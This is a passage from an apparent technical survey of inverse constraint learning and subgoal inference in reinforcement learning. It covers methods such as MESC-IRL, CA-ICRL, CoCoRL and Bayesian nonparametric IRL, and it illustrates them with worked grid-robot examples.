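The choice of budget matters more than the scaling argument suggests, because the network's output cannot exceed 1. If the budget in the wet-cell example is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the cost of the wet cell cannot rise to 2 to compensate. The loop still ends up crossing on one run in ten, but only by putting a cost of 0.11 on the dry detour, even though the detour is harmless. Gaurav and colleagues saw this effect on their grids, where raising the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 spread high costs over more cells.

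They also applied the method to recordings of German motorway traffic, for which nobody knows the true constraint. From about 100 trajectories, all three methods learned that the gap to the car in front should grow with speed. At 20 metres per second, the required gap was roughly 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the cars, or three to four seconds. The method of Gaurav and colleagues gave high costs to fewer of the situations the human drivers had been in. For lane changes, only their method learned a sensible rule, which requires a car far from its target lane to move towards it and lets a car close to the lane drift either way.

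The method learns only one constraint. It should also take longer to train than the two baselines, because every round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

### A price for each violation

Some rules are worth breaking for a good enough reason. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, take the example of a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. For them, a soft constraint has a price: the agent pays a penalty for each violation and weighs it against the reward. Their method, MESC-IRL, subtracts a learned penalty from the nominal reward. The penalty is a weighted sum of features, and each weight changes in proportion to

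(how often the policy meets the feature) − (how often the expert meets it).

Because the method builds on maximum causal entropy, it also works with random dynamics.

For an expert who crosses the wet cell on one run in ten, the penalty settles at 2 + ln 9 ≈ 4.2, equivalent to about four extra moves. This matches the feasibility of 0.015 in the ICRL calculation, since −ln 0.015 ≈ 4.2. A fixed penalty and a limit on how often the agent crosses lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If building work made the detour five moves longer, an agent with the 4.2 penalty would cross the wet cell on 94% of runs, while an agent with a limit of 0.1 would still cross on at most 10%. The penalty makes sense for the driver in an emergency, and the limit makes more sense if water damages the robot.

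Penalties are hard to compare between environments with different reward scales, so Glazier and colleagues convert them into probabilities:

probability that a step is constrained = sigmoid( (penalty − σ) / σ ),

where σ combines the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. A penalty of 3σ gives 0.88 and a penalty of σ gives 0.5, but a penalty of zero still gives 0.27. The number does not depend directly on how many demonstrations support the penalty, so it measures the severity of a rule better than the evidence for it.

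The tests of MESC-IRL used 9-by-9 grids and ten sets of up to 100 demonstrations. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and no randomness, it marked fewer false constraints than their method when demonstrations were scarce and did about as well when they were plentiful. On random grids where 10% of actions failed, it rarely rated an unconstrained step as much more suspicious than it should have. However, all true constraints had a penalty of 50, compared with 4 for a move. The tests therefore don't show whether the method can distinguish a mild rule from a severe one, which is the main attraction of graded constraints.

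### Probabilities for sets of constraints

With few demonstrations, many different constraints fit about equally well, and a method that returns only the best one conceals this. The Bayesian alternative is to compute the posterior, the probability of each possible constraint given the demonstrations. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for small discrete environments. They treat both the set of constrained states and the size of the penalty for entering them as unknown, and explore the possibilities by random sampling:

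1. Start from a guess about the constrained states and the penalty.
2. Propose a small change, such as adding or removing one state, or adjusting the penalty slightly.
3. Solve the resulting MDP and compute how likely its expert would be to produce the demonstrations.
4. Keep the change if the demonstrations become more likely. Otherwise keep it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one.

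Over many repetitions, the fraction in which the set includes a state approximates the posterior probability that the state is constrained. Because the likelihood is a product over single steps, the method can use fragments of trajectories and even isolated state-action pairs.

In the three-corridor example, if corridor 1 is closed and corridor 3 is as likely to be closed as open, one demonstrator who takes corridor 2 raises the probability that corridor 3 is closed from 0.5 to 0.58. Ten such demonstrators raise it to 0.96. Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule gave the same answer for one demonstrator as for ten.

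A finite penalty also allows for the single violation. Suppose nine demonstrators take corridor 2 and one takes corridor 1. These ten trips are about 700 times as likely with a penalty of 4 for using corridor 1 as with no penalty, so the posterior strongly favours the rule against corridor 1, which the greedy search had to discard.

Papadimitriou's doctoral thesis, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the Bayesian method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier approaches and led to safer policies, including with imperfect demonstrations and random dynamics. The posterior can also be used to find where another demonstration would help most, such as around a state whose probability of being forbidden is near 0.5. The method requires a lot of computation because an MDP must be solved for every proposal. A hierarchical version infers constraints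 in parts of the environment and then combines them.

A sequel, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), avoids the repeated solving by scoring only the recorded trajectories instead of computing new policies. A user sorts demonstrations into ranked groups, and the method looks for penalties under which the better groups score higher. It allows violations to differ in severity and doesn't require the user to compare every pair of demonstrations.

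### A distribution over feasibility

Sampling whole sets of constraints is impractical for a robot with continuous states. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces VICRL, which instead extends the feasibility function. For each state-action pair, its network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution over the feasibility ζ. A Beta distribution describes an unknown probability. If all values of that probability are equally likely at first, Beta(a, b) is the updated distribution after a − 1 successes and b − 1 failures. Its mean is a / (a + b).

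The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so VICRL uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match q within a convenient family. It trains the network to maximise

E_q[ ln P(demonstrations | ζ) ] − D_KL( q ‖ prior ).

The first term favours distributions that explain the demonstrations, and the second, a KL term, keeps them close to a prior. Malik and colleagues' penalty had a similar purpose but only pulled feasibility towards 1, whereas the KL term also controls how wide each distribution is. The agent then trains against constraints drawn from these distributions, which makes it cautious.

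VICRL mostly beat Malik and colleagues' method in the benchmark, but those scores measure the policies and do not show that the distributions were wide where the demonstrations left the constraints unclear.

### Constraints at a chosen confidence

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier Bayesian methods use the mean of the distribution, which can be the same for a little data and for a lot. Their method, CA-ICRL, instead lets the user choose a confidence level. At 90% confidence, CA-ICRL replaces the feasibility with the 10% quantile of its Beta distribution, which the true feasibility exceeds with 90% probability.

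For example, the feasibility of a lane change could be the share of people who would call it safe. If all eight people asked approve, the distribution is Beta(9, 1). If 89 of 98 approve, it is Beta(90, 10). Both have a mean of 0.9.

| | Beta(9, 1) | Beta(90, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value used at 90% confidence | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Value used at 50% confidence | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Value used at 30% confidence | 0.96 | 0.92 |

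Suppose the car may only take actions with a feasibility of at least 0.8. At 90% confidence, it must avoid the lane change with eight judgements but may make it with 98, so more data permits a looser constraint. At 50% confidence or less, the smaller sample gives the looser constraint. A user who wants the constraint to be cautious when data is scarce therefore has to choose a high confidence level.

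In CA-ICRL, a network compares a given trajectory with each expert trajectory. For each comparison it outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which are used as fractional counts for and against feasibility. More demonstrations add more counts and can therefore narrow the distribution. The rest of the method follows the ICRL loop, with the quantile in place of ζ. If the resulting policy earns less reward than the user needs, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level.

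Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on the benchmark's five robots, with added random noise, and on its two highway tasks, repeating every experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum. CA-ICRL generally earned more reward and broke the limits less often than VICRL and three other baselines, though some of the differences on the pendulum were not statistically significant. On the walker, they also varied the two quantities that the user controls:

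- With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% lowered both the violation rate and the reward.
- At 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations.

Subramanian and colleagues use a 70% confidence level, which is the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. They read a violation rate below 30% as agreement with this level, but the level doesn't determine how often runs violate the true constraint. A slightly loose constraint could lead to a violation on every run, and a strict enough one could lead to none. They acknowledge that the policy isn't guaranteed to respect the true constraint.

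The counts also come from a trained network, not from real judgements, so the stated confidence is only as good as the training. A calibration test on 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories offers some support: the predicted feasibility matched the actual labels better than VICRL's on four robots and about equally well on the pendulum. The method still assumes that the experts never break the rules. It is also slow because it compares every policy trajectory with every demonstration. The robot experiments took 80 hours on average on two high-end graphics processors.

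Newer methods use uncertainty in other ways. CA-ICRL can show that there are too few demonstrations, but not which ones to collect. Qiu and colleagues' active method chooses which demonstrations to collect, but it needs the robot's equations of motion. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, learn a maximum-entropy policy that respects several demonstrated constraints of different types at once. Their 2026 method, SafeQIL, allows for uncertainty about individual states.

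## Constraints shared by several tasks or demonstrators

An expert doing one task visits only part of the environment, and the rest could be forbidden or merely out of the way. The operator's eight moves leave open whether the robot may turn back at B4 or step up from B3 to A3. Suppose the operator records a second task, taking the key from the door back to A1. The robot moves down, left twice, up and left twice. This recording shows that both moves are allowed. It also adds evidence that the wet cell is forbidden, because the route through A4 would have taken four moves instead of six.

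Both effects depend on the constraint staying the same while the reward changes. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up.

### One cost function, many rewards

Kim and colleagues assume that the reward rₖ of each of K tasks is known. They look for a single cost function c that explains what every expert gave up:

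max over c, min over policies π₁, …, π_K, max over multipliers λ₁, …, λ_K > 0 of
Σₖ [ J(Eₖ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc) ],

where Eₖ is the expert's policy in task k. With one task, this is the three-level game that Hugessen and colleagues later simplified. All tasks share c, but each has its own multiplier. If a move costs 10 in one task and 1 in another, the same wet cell needs a price ten times as high in the first, and separate multipliers provide for this.

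The program keeps only cost functions c under which every expert's total cost is at most zero. It then alternates between training one policy per task to maximize reward at a total cost of at most zero, and changing c to raise the cost of all policies found so far relative to the experts' cost.

Constraints learned from one expert tend to forbid everything that expert did not do. Pooling data from several experts counters this, because a state that any one of them visited counts as allowed in every task.

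### What the guarantee covers

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round of training produces a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert, and that this policy's total cost under the true constraint exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. Here T is the number of steps and ε̄ is a training error that shrinks towards zero over many rounds.

The reward guarantee holds because the program sets the cost limit to the expert's own cost. The expert's policy is therefore always permitted, so the best permitted policy earns at least as much reward. The safety guarantee holds because the true constraint is among the candidates. If no candidate assigns the policy a much higher cost than the expert, then neither does the true constraint. The expert need not be optimal for either guarantee to hold.

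Recovering the true constraint c, which the theorem does not guarantee, would take far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that |S|·|A| (states times actions) optimal experts determine c up to scale if each would earn more reward without the constraint and no expert's behaviour is a mixture of the others'. The robot's floor, with eight cells and four actions, would need 32 such experts. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems, because a constraint only has to be right where the agent's tasks might lead it.

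The result for new tasks assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution. Given enough training tasks, the policy's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most 2εT, and its average cost is higher by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T. The required number of tasks grows in proportion to (2T/ε)², which is four million for T = 100 steps and ε = 0.1, so the theorem shows that more tasks help but can't be used to predict performance with only ten.

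### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested a simulated ant-like robot that had to cross a maze from one of two starting points to one of ten goals. The robot could walk through walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. The experts knew where the walls were, but the learner did not. A planner chose the route on a 10-by-10 map and a trained controller moved the ant, so the main difficulty was learning which cells were walls.

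A network trained on one task marked false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Taking the average or maximum of the outputs of ten separately trained networks did not work either. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls, and the policies matched the experts' reward and violations on every task after a single round. The test used the same ten goals as the demonstrations, so it does not measure how well the constraint works for a new goal.

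Kim and colleagues also ran single-task tests in which the ant had to keep below a speed of 0.75 or stay on one side of a sloping line. They specified in advance that the limit was a linear function of speed or position. After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for the line, compared with 0.246 and 0.311 for a loose adaptation of Chou and colleagues' 2018 method. The adaptation used an ordinary policy search instead of hit-and-run sampling, which is impractical for runs of over 1,000 steps, and a regression instead of the integer program.

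*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task method to train control barrier functions, which controllers use to keep a system inside a safe region. The learned constraint is again a backward reachable tube, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows.

### Safe mixtures when the rewards are unknown

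Recordings of human drivers do not come with a known reward, since nobody knows each driver's route and preferences. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that learns constraints without a known reward. It needs a list of features and demonstrations that respect the constraints.

Let f(π) be the feature totals of a policy, meaning the expected discounted sum of each feature over a run. Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights φ, so the total cost of a policy is the same weighted sum of its totals:

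J(π, c) = φ · f(π) ≤ ε.

In a finite MDP this assumption costs nothing, because the visits to each state-action pair can serve as the features.

Two safe policies can be mixed by tossing a coin before each run to decide which one to follow. The mixture's feature totals are the average of the two policies' totals, so its cost is the average of their costs, which is within the limit because both costs are. The same holds for any number of policies, any weights and any number of constraints. Every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the experts' totals is therefore safe, even though the constraints are unknown. These averages form the convex hull of the experts' points.

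Suppose a hospital robot has two features, the minutes per trip it spends in the ward and in the kitchen. Three experts have the totals (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), which form a triangle. A policy with (0.8, 0.8) is safe because

0.4 · (2, 0) + 0.4 · (0, 2) + 0.2 · (0, 0) = (0.8, 0.8).

A policy with (1.5, 1.5) spends three minutes in total in the two rooms, while no average of the experts spends more than two. The hospital's rule may be "at most two minutes altogether", which bans this policy, or "at most two minutes in each room", which allows it. All three experts obey both rules, so CoCoRL has to exclude the policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints under which every expert acted optimally and the policy breaks a rule.

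Known rewards could settle the question. If the expert at (2, 0) earned a point per minute in either room and acted optimally, then (1.5, 1.5) must be forbidden, because it would have earned 3 points instead of 2. If that expert earned points only in the ward, the choice is no evidence about the kitchen.

### Why a penalty cannot replace the limit

Inverse reinforcement learning also works without known rewards, but Lindner and colleagues prove two propositions against using it to infer a reward from the experts instead of learning the constraints. A machine with two motors illustrates both. At each step it runs motor A or motor B, and neither may do more than half of the work, so the only safe policy is to choose each motor half of the time.

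Their first proposition is that plain inverse reinforcement learning can produce unsafe policies. Any reward that makes the expert's even split optimal must be equal for both motors. Running motor A all the time is then optimal too, even though it breaks the limit.

The second proposition is that there may be no shared penalty that makes the experts' behavior optimal in every task, even if the rewards are known. Suppose two experts must each split their work evenly between motors A and B. The first earns 1 from either motor, while the second earns 0 from A and 1 from B. The first expert's even split is optimal only if the penalty is the same on both motors. But then B is better by 1 for the second expert, so an even split is not optimal.

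Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their method, which scales the constraint separately for each task. They are right in the example, where a cost of 1 on motor B, with a multiplier of 0 for the indifferent expert and 1 for the other, makes the motors equal for both experts. But a third expert who prefers A would need a cost on A, which no choice of multipliers provides. The machine has two limits, whereas Kim and colleagues' theory assumes a single true cost function.

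### How cautious the safe set is

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. CoCoRL always returned safe policies. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning broke the limits, including one that received the true rewards. At a simulated road junction, the inferred rewards usually prevented crashes, but the cars broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these rules conflicted with the new reward.

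This safety makes CoCoRL conservative. If the new reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best point of the triangle is always a corner. Each corner is an expert, so CoCoRL then does no better than the best single demonstrator. A baseline that stored the demonstrated policies and replayed the best one earned exactly as much reward as CoCoRL on the grids. For this reason, Kim and colleagues argue that CoCoRL cannot meaningfully generalise.

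The hull limits a policy's totals, not its individual actions. When Lindner and colleagues moved from a grid where the agent sometimes slipped to one where it never did, the replayed policies became unsafe, but CoCoRL trained a new policy within the old limits and stayed safe.

At the junction, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the safe set was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still. More varied experts enlarge the set. If the hospital allows two minutes in each room, an expert who likes both rooms will eventually record (2, 2), and the triangle becomes a square that contains (1.5, 1.5). Lindner and colleagues prove that CoCoRL converges to the best safe policy as the set grows, provided the experts are at least roughly optimal and the new rewards resemble theirs. But the number of corners of the set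 can grow very fast with the number of features.

The demonstrations also have to be safe. One unsafe demonstration at (3, 3) would make (1.5, 1.5) count as safe, because that point lies halfway between (3, 3) and (0, 0).

### Splitting one reward into a task and a constraint

A restriction on what the task reward may look like can take the place of a known reward. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer an overall reward r from the demonstrations and write it as

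r = r_task + r_constraint.

The task part may use only a few features that the user selects, such as the distance to the goal. Among the rewards these features allow, the program looks for the one whose policy is closest, in KL divergence, to the policy for r. The rest of r becomes the constraint. For a new task, the user supplies a new task reward, and the program keeps the cost of each step below the highest cost of any demonstrated step.

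In simulation, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues recorded 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested the learned constraint with that object and two new ones. The robot succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials and beat the next best method, ICRL, by up to 72%. A real robot arm learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object.

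The quality of the split between task and constraint depends on the choice of features. On the robot's floor, if the task part can use only "at the door", it cannot explain the detour, so avoiding A4 becomes part of the constraint. If it can also use "in the bottom row", a preference for that row explains the detour, and the constraint has little left to explain.

*Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) instead learns starting guesses for the reward and the constraints from related tasks, then adapts them to a new task with a few demonstrations.

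### Demonstrators who obey different rules

Pooling demonstrations can produce the wrong constraint when the demonstrators do not share one. If cars keep 20 metres from the vehicle in front and trucks keep 40, a constraint learned from the combined recordings would allow 20 metres, which is dangerous for a truck. Traffic recordings may not reliably label vehicles by type. Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, sort the recordings without labels and learn one constraint for each type of demonstrator.

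The method relies on the fact that two different policies always visit state-action pairs with different frequencies. A neural network estimates how often each type of demonstrator visits each pair, and each demonstration is assigned to the type most likely to have produced it. The method compares whole trajectories because two types may act alike at many single steps. It then trains a feasibility function and a policy for each type, with a bonus for policies that are easy to tell apart, and repeats the sorting with the improved estimates.

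Qiao and colleagues tested this on two types of simulated robot, one moving forwards and one backwards, with opposite limits on position. The table gives the violation rates for each type, averaged over three seeds. The baseline is Malik and colleagues' method, which learns a single constraint for all demonstrators.

| Robot | Limits at | One constraint for all | One constraint per type |
|---|---|---|---|
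| Half-cheetah | ±3 | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | ±3 | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | ±0.01 | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | ±0.1 | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

The sorting also recovered after Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the demonstrations in the first round, though robots that run in opposite directions are easy to separate. In a preliminary test on German motorway recordings, where one type kept a distance of at least 20 metres and the other at least 40, the learned policies mostly kept the right distance.

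The method attributes differences between the types to their constraints. Two drivers who obey the same law but prefer different routes would also look like two types, and the program could represent their preferences as constraints.

### Same rules, different preferences

Shah and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their 2026 method, MOCI. All demonstrators share one set of forbidden states C, but they belong to K groups with different rewards, and nobody has labelled the groups. The model adds up the maximum-entropy formula over the groups:

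P(τ) = Σₖ pₖ · exp(Rₖ(τ)) / Zₖ(C) if C allows τ, and 0 otherwise,

where pₖ is the share of group k, and Rₖ is its reward, a weighted sum of features with unknown weights. The program repeats three steps:

1. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that each group produced it.
2. Update the shares and reward weights of the groups, counting each demonstration in proportion to these probabilities.
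3. Run Scobee and Sastry's greedy search for forbidden states, using the likelihood of all groups together.

In the tests on grids with water, half of the demonstrators preferred walking on grass and half on rocks. With ten demonstrations from each group on a 6-by-6 grid, MOCI learned that one group strongly preferred grass and the other rocks. Mixing the groups also helps MOCI infer the constraints, because demonstrators who prefer rocks cross tiles that the others avoid, which rules those tiles out as candidate constraints.

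On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI learned constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the maximum-likelihood search of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for ICRL. MOCI took more than twice as long as the search but about a thirteenth as long as ICRL.

The grouping explains little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with a single group on the same mixed demonstrations, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two groups, and it varied by more than 0.03 between sets of demonstrations. The gain more likely comes from fitting the reward weights to the data, which neither older method does. The groups are more useful to someone who also wants to know what each demonstrator prefers.

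The user has to choose the number of groups, K, in advance. With too few groups, the method fits one distorted reward to demonstrators with different preferences, which can then produce false constraints. With too many, it splits one kind of demonstrator into several groups.

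## Splitting demonstrations into subgoals

Shah and colleagues' method assumes that each demonstrator pursues one reward throughout a recording. But a demonstrator can pursue several goals in turn, like the operator who fetches the key and then opens the door. The trip to the key looks like a mistake if we treat the door as the only goal, but it makes sense if we split the recording at the key and give each part its own goal.

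### One goal or two

Suppose we know that the wet cell is forbidden. The other seven cells form a line from the key to the door: A1, A2, A3, B3, B4, B5, A5. At every cell between the two ends, the robot can move towards its goal or away from it. Moving away adds two moves, one to make the mistake and one to undo it. As in the maximum-entropy model, we assume that the probability of a move falls exponentially with the length of the shortest path to the goal that starts with it. A move towards the goal then has probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881 and a move away has probability 0.119. At A1 only one move is possible, so its probability is 1.

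If the door is the only goal, the operator's first two moves go the wrong way and the last five go the right way. The probability of all eight moves is

0.119² · 1 · 0.881⁵ ≈ 0.0075.

If the goal is the key for the first two moves and the door for the rest, it is

0.881² · 1 · 0.881⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The cut makes the recording about 55 times as likely because the operator moves left from A2 and A3 on the first visit but not on the second.

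Extra cuts can also explain real mistakes. If the operator accidentally steps back once, a third goal one cell behind the robot fully explains the step. A method therefore needs to penalize additional subgoals.

### Letting the number of subgoals grow

Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign every recorded state-action pair to a subgoal. In the simplest version, a subgoal g is one state, with a constant positive reward in that state and zero everywhere else. A demonstrator heading for g chooses action a in state s with probability

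P(a | s, g) = exp(α · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(α · Q(s, a′, g)),

where Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking a and then heading for g in the best way, and α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. The calculation above uses this rule with α = 1 and with Q equal to minus the number of moves.

The penalty for adding a subgoal comes from the Chinese restaurant process, a standard way to assign probabilities to groupings when the number of groups is unknown. The recorded moves are treated as customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables, and each table has its own subgoal. Customer i joins a table where n people already sit with probability n / (i − 1 + η), and starts a new table with probability η / (i − 1 + η). Customers are therefore more likely to join larger tables, and a small η keeps the number of tables low.

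With η = 1, the process makes one table of all eight of the operator's moves 42 times as probable as a split into two and six. The second table also needs a location for its subgoal, which adds another factor of 7 because Michini and How consider only states that the demonstrator visited. The total penalty of 294 exceeds the gain of 55, so a single goal is more probable. With α = 2, the gain rises to e⁸ ≈ 2,981 and two goals are about ten times as probable as one. Raising η to 10 instead lowers the penalty to about 29, which makes two goals about twice as probable as one. The inferred number of subgoals thus depends on α and η, which the user chooses.

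There are far too many groupings to compare them all, so the method samples them:

1. For each subgoal, draw a new location, favouring states that make the moves at its table likely.
2. For each move, draw a new table, with probability proportional to the number of other moves there (or η for a new table) times P(a | s, g).
3. Repeat many times and return the most frequent result.

The method solves one planning problem for each visited state at the start and none afterwards, whereas most other inverse reinforcement learning methods solve a new one in every round. On a 400-cell grid, Michini and How's program took 15.3 seconds to start, compared with about half a second for three older algorithms, but each round took 0.21 seconds, versus 1.2 to 3.3 seconds for the older ones.

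In one test, five demonstrations passed through four subgoals and ended where they began. The three older algorithms never settled on a reward that fitted the data, because each looked for a single reward. The subgoal method found all four locations. When a single reward had generated the demonstrations, the subgoal method did about as well as the others. The demonstrators always acted optimally for their current goal, which made them easier to learn from than people.

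### When and where a subgoal applies

Michini and How's grouping ignores the order of the moves, which makes it bad at predicting what the demonstrator will do next. Suppose the method has correctly assigned two moves to the key and six to the door, with η = 1. The next move then belongs to the key with probability 2/9, to the door with probability 6/9 and to a new subgoal with probability 1/9. These probabilities are the same in every cell, whether or not the robot holds the key. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues identify this as the method's central limitation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018). The robot can still visit the subgoals in the order the demonstrator reached them, but this ordering is added after inference, so it does not help the method tell a stray move from a real change of goal.

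Their own model replaces the restaurant process with one that depends on distance, so that moves close to each other are more likely to share a subgoal. It comes in two versions:

- In the spatial version, every state belongs to one subgoal. This suits a demonstrator with a fixed strategy, and it lets the model predict actions in states near the recorded ones.
- In the temporal version, the subgoal depends on when the move happened, so the same state can serve different subgoals at different times.

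The key-and-door task needs the temporal version, since A3 serves the key first and the door later.

Šošić and colleagues also criticise the rule used to choose actions. Doubling the assumed reward at a subgoal doubles Q, which has the same effect as doubling α. In the example above, that alone would change the answer from one goal to two, although the task is the same. They therefore use a score based on the actions' relative advantages that does not change when the reward is rescaled or a constant is added to it. The old rule also tends to place subgoals in the wrong spots. Given a recording that goes straight up the middle of a grid, it rates the upper corners as likely goals, because an agent with noisy movements can easily reach a corner and stay there.

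Šošić and colleagues report that their model beat the original method and other inverse reinforcement learning methods on every task they tried, including tasks where the expert's true reward was not made of subgoals.

### Transitions shared by several demonstrations

Another way to find the cuts is to look at the motion itself. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, start from the observation that important events in physical tasks, such as touching an object, often coincide with a change in how the robot moves. Their method has four steps:

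1. Slide a short window along each demonstration and group similar windows, which amounts to describing the motion by a few simple linear rules.
2. Mark a transition wherever neighbouring windows fall into different groups.
3. Group the marked states from all demonstrations by place and time. Each resulting region becomes a subgoal.
4. Learn a reward with the maximum-entropy method, after adding a memory of completed subgoals to the state.

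The memory v has one bit for each subgoal, and a bit can switch on only if the previous one is already on. The reward is a weighted sum of ordinary features and these bits:

R(s, a, v) = θ_f · f(s, a) + θ_s · v.

For the robot, v would contain a bit for the key and a bit for the door. If the reward at each step is the number of bits that are on, the best policy is to fetch the key and then go to the door. Stepping on and off the key cell gains nothing, because the key bit stays on. The bits switch on in a fixed order, so k subgoals multiply the number of states by only k + 1, whereas remembering the whole history would multiply it by a factor exponential in the history's length.

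Krishnan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to park between two others. From five demonstrations, the method found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it before reversing. After 1,250 practice runs, the car parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline without segments. They then hid the car's speed from the learner, so that the right action depended on what had happened before. After 2,000 runs, the success rate was 86%, compared with less than 10% for the baseline.

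With the speed hidden, the best policy found at any point in training scored 0.44 with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and 0.96 with the full method. Placing rewards at the ends of the segments, without any inverse reinforcement learning, scored 0.93. Most of the improvement in score therefore came from cutting the demonstrations into segments, while the learned rewards mainly made training faster.

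However, motion can change without the goal changing. On the robot's floor, the operator turns at A1, but also at A3, B3 and B5, where only the shape of the route requires it. Krishnan and colleagues found that adding segments slowed training by 60% in a maze with a single path. The method also assumes that every demonstration reaches the same subgoals in the same order.

### A goal and constraints for each segment

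All the numbers so far were computed with the rule about the wet cell built into the program. Without that rule, the operator's detour through the bottom row looks irrational again, even with the demonstration cut at the key. Two more subgoals, at B3 and B5, can imitate the missing rule by making the dry route the shortest way from each subgoal to the next. But these two subgoals don't help on a floor where the puddle is somewhere else.

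Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore infer a subgoal and a set of local constraints for each segment, from a single demonstration. Their candidates come from features such as the distance between a tool and the centre line of a pipe. A constraint requires the feature to stay within a tolerance ζ of its average value in the segment:

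| feature − average | ≤ ζ.

The program excludes features that are not steady in any part of the recording. For each segment, it then considers applying either all the remaining constraints or none. When constraints apply, the model sets the probability of entering a forbidden state to zero and rescales the other probabilities. Sampling follows Michini and How's method, except that it draws a subgoal and its constraints together.

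The main test was to slide a clamp along a pipe without touching it. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe and was then tested on other pipes, with 100 random starting positions for each. The table gives the number of successes. The last two rows are for two values of η, the higher of which produces more subgoals.

| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
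|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy reward | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Subgoals and constraints | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 95 / 98 |

Subgoals alone failed on every new pipe, whether the method used 3 or 17, because points copied from a straight pipe don't follow a curve. The constraint to stay on the centre line applies to any pipe, curved or straight. With the learned constraints, a robot arm also threaded a real clamp around several bends and put a screwdriver into a pegboard.

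Much of this success depends on the features, which Park and colleagues chose by hand and which already measure alignment with the pipe. Their test for a constraint is also weaker than Scobee and Sastry's, which depends on whether an unconstrained expert would have behaved differently. Park and colleagues count a feature as constrained if it merely stays steady, so a demonstrator who happens to hold the tool at the same height throughout can produce a false constraint.

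### Options and hierarchical imitation

Subgoals are closely related to options, which are reusable sub-policies. An option consists of the states where it may start, a policy to follow, and a stopping rule. For example, "fetch the key" could be an option that may start anywhere, heads for A1 and stops there. A higher-level policy chooses among options instead of single moves. Michini and How point out that each inferred subgoal yields an option whose policy is the best one for reaching that subgoal.

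Other methods learn options from demonstrations without first inferring a goal. Some group the recorded states by distance, while others alternate between estimating which sub-policy produced each step and improving the sub-policies. Šošić and colleagues note that one of the more principled methods of this kind still requires the user to specify the number of sub-policies.

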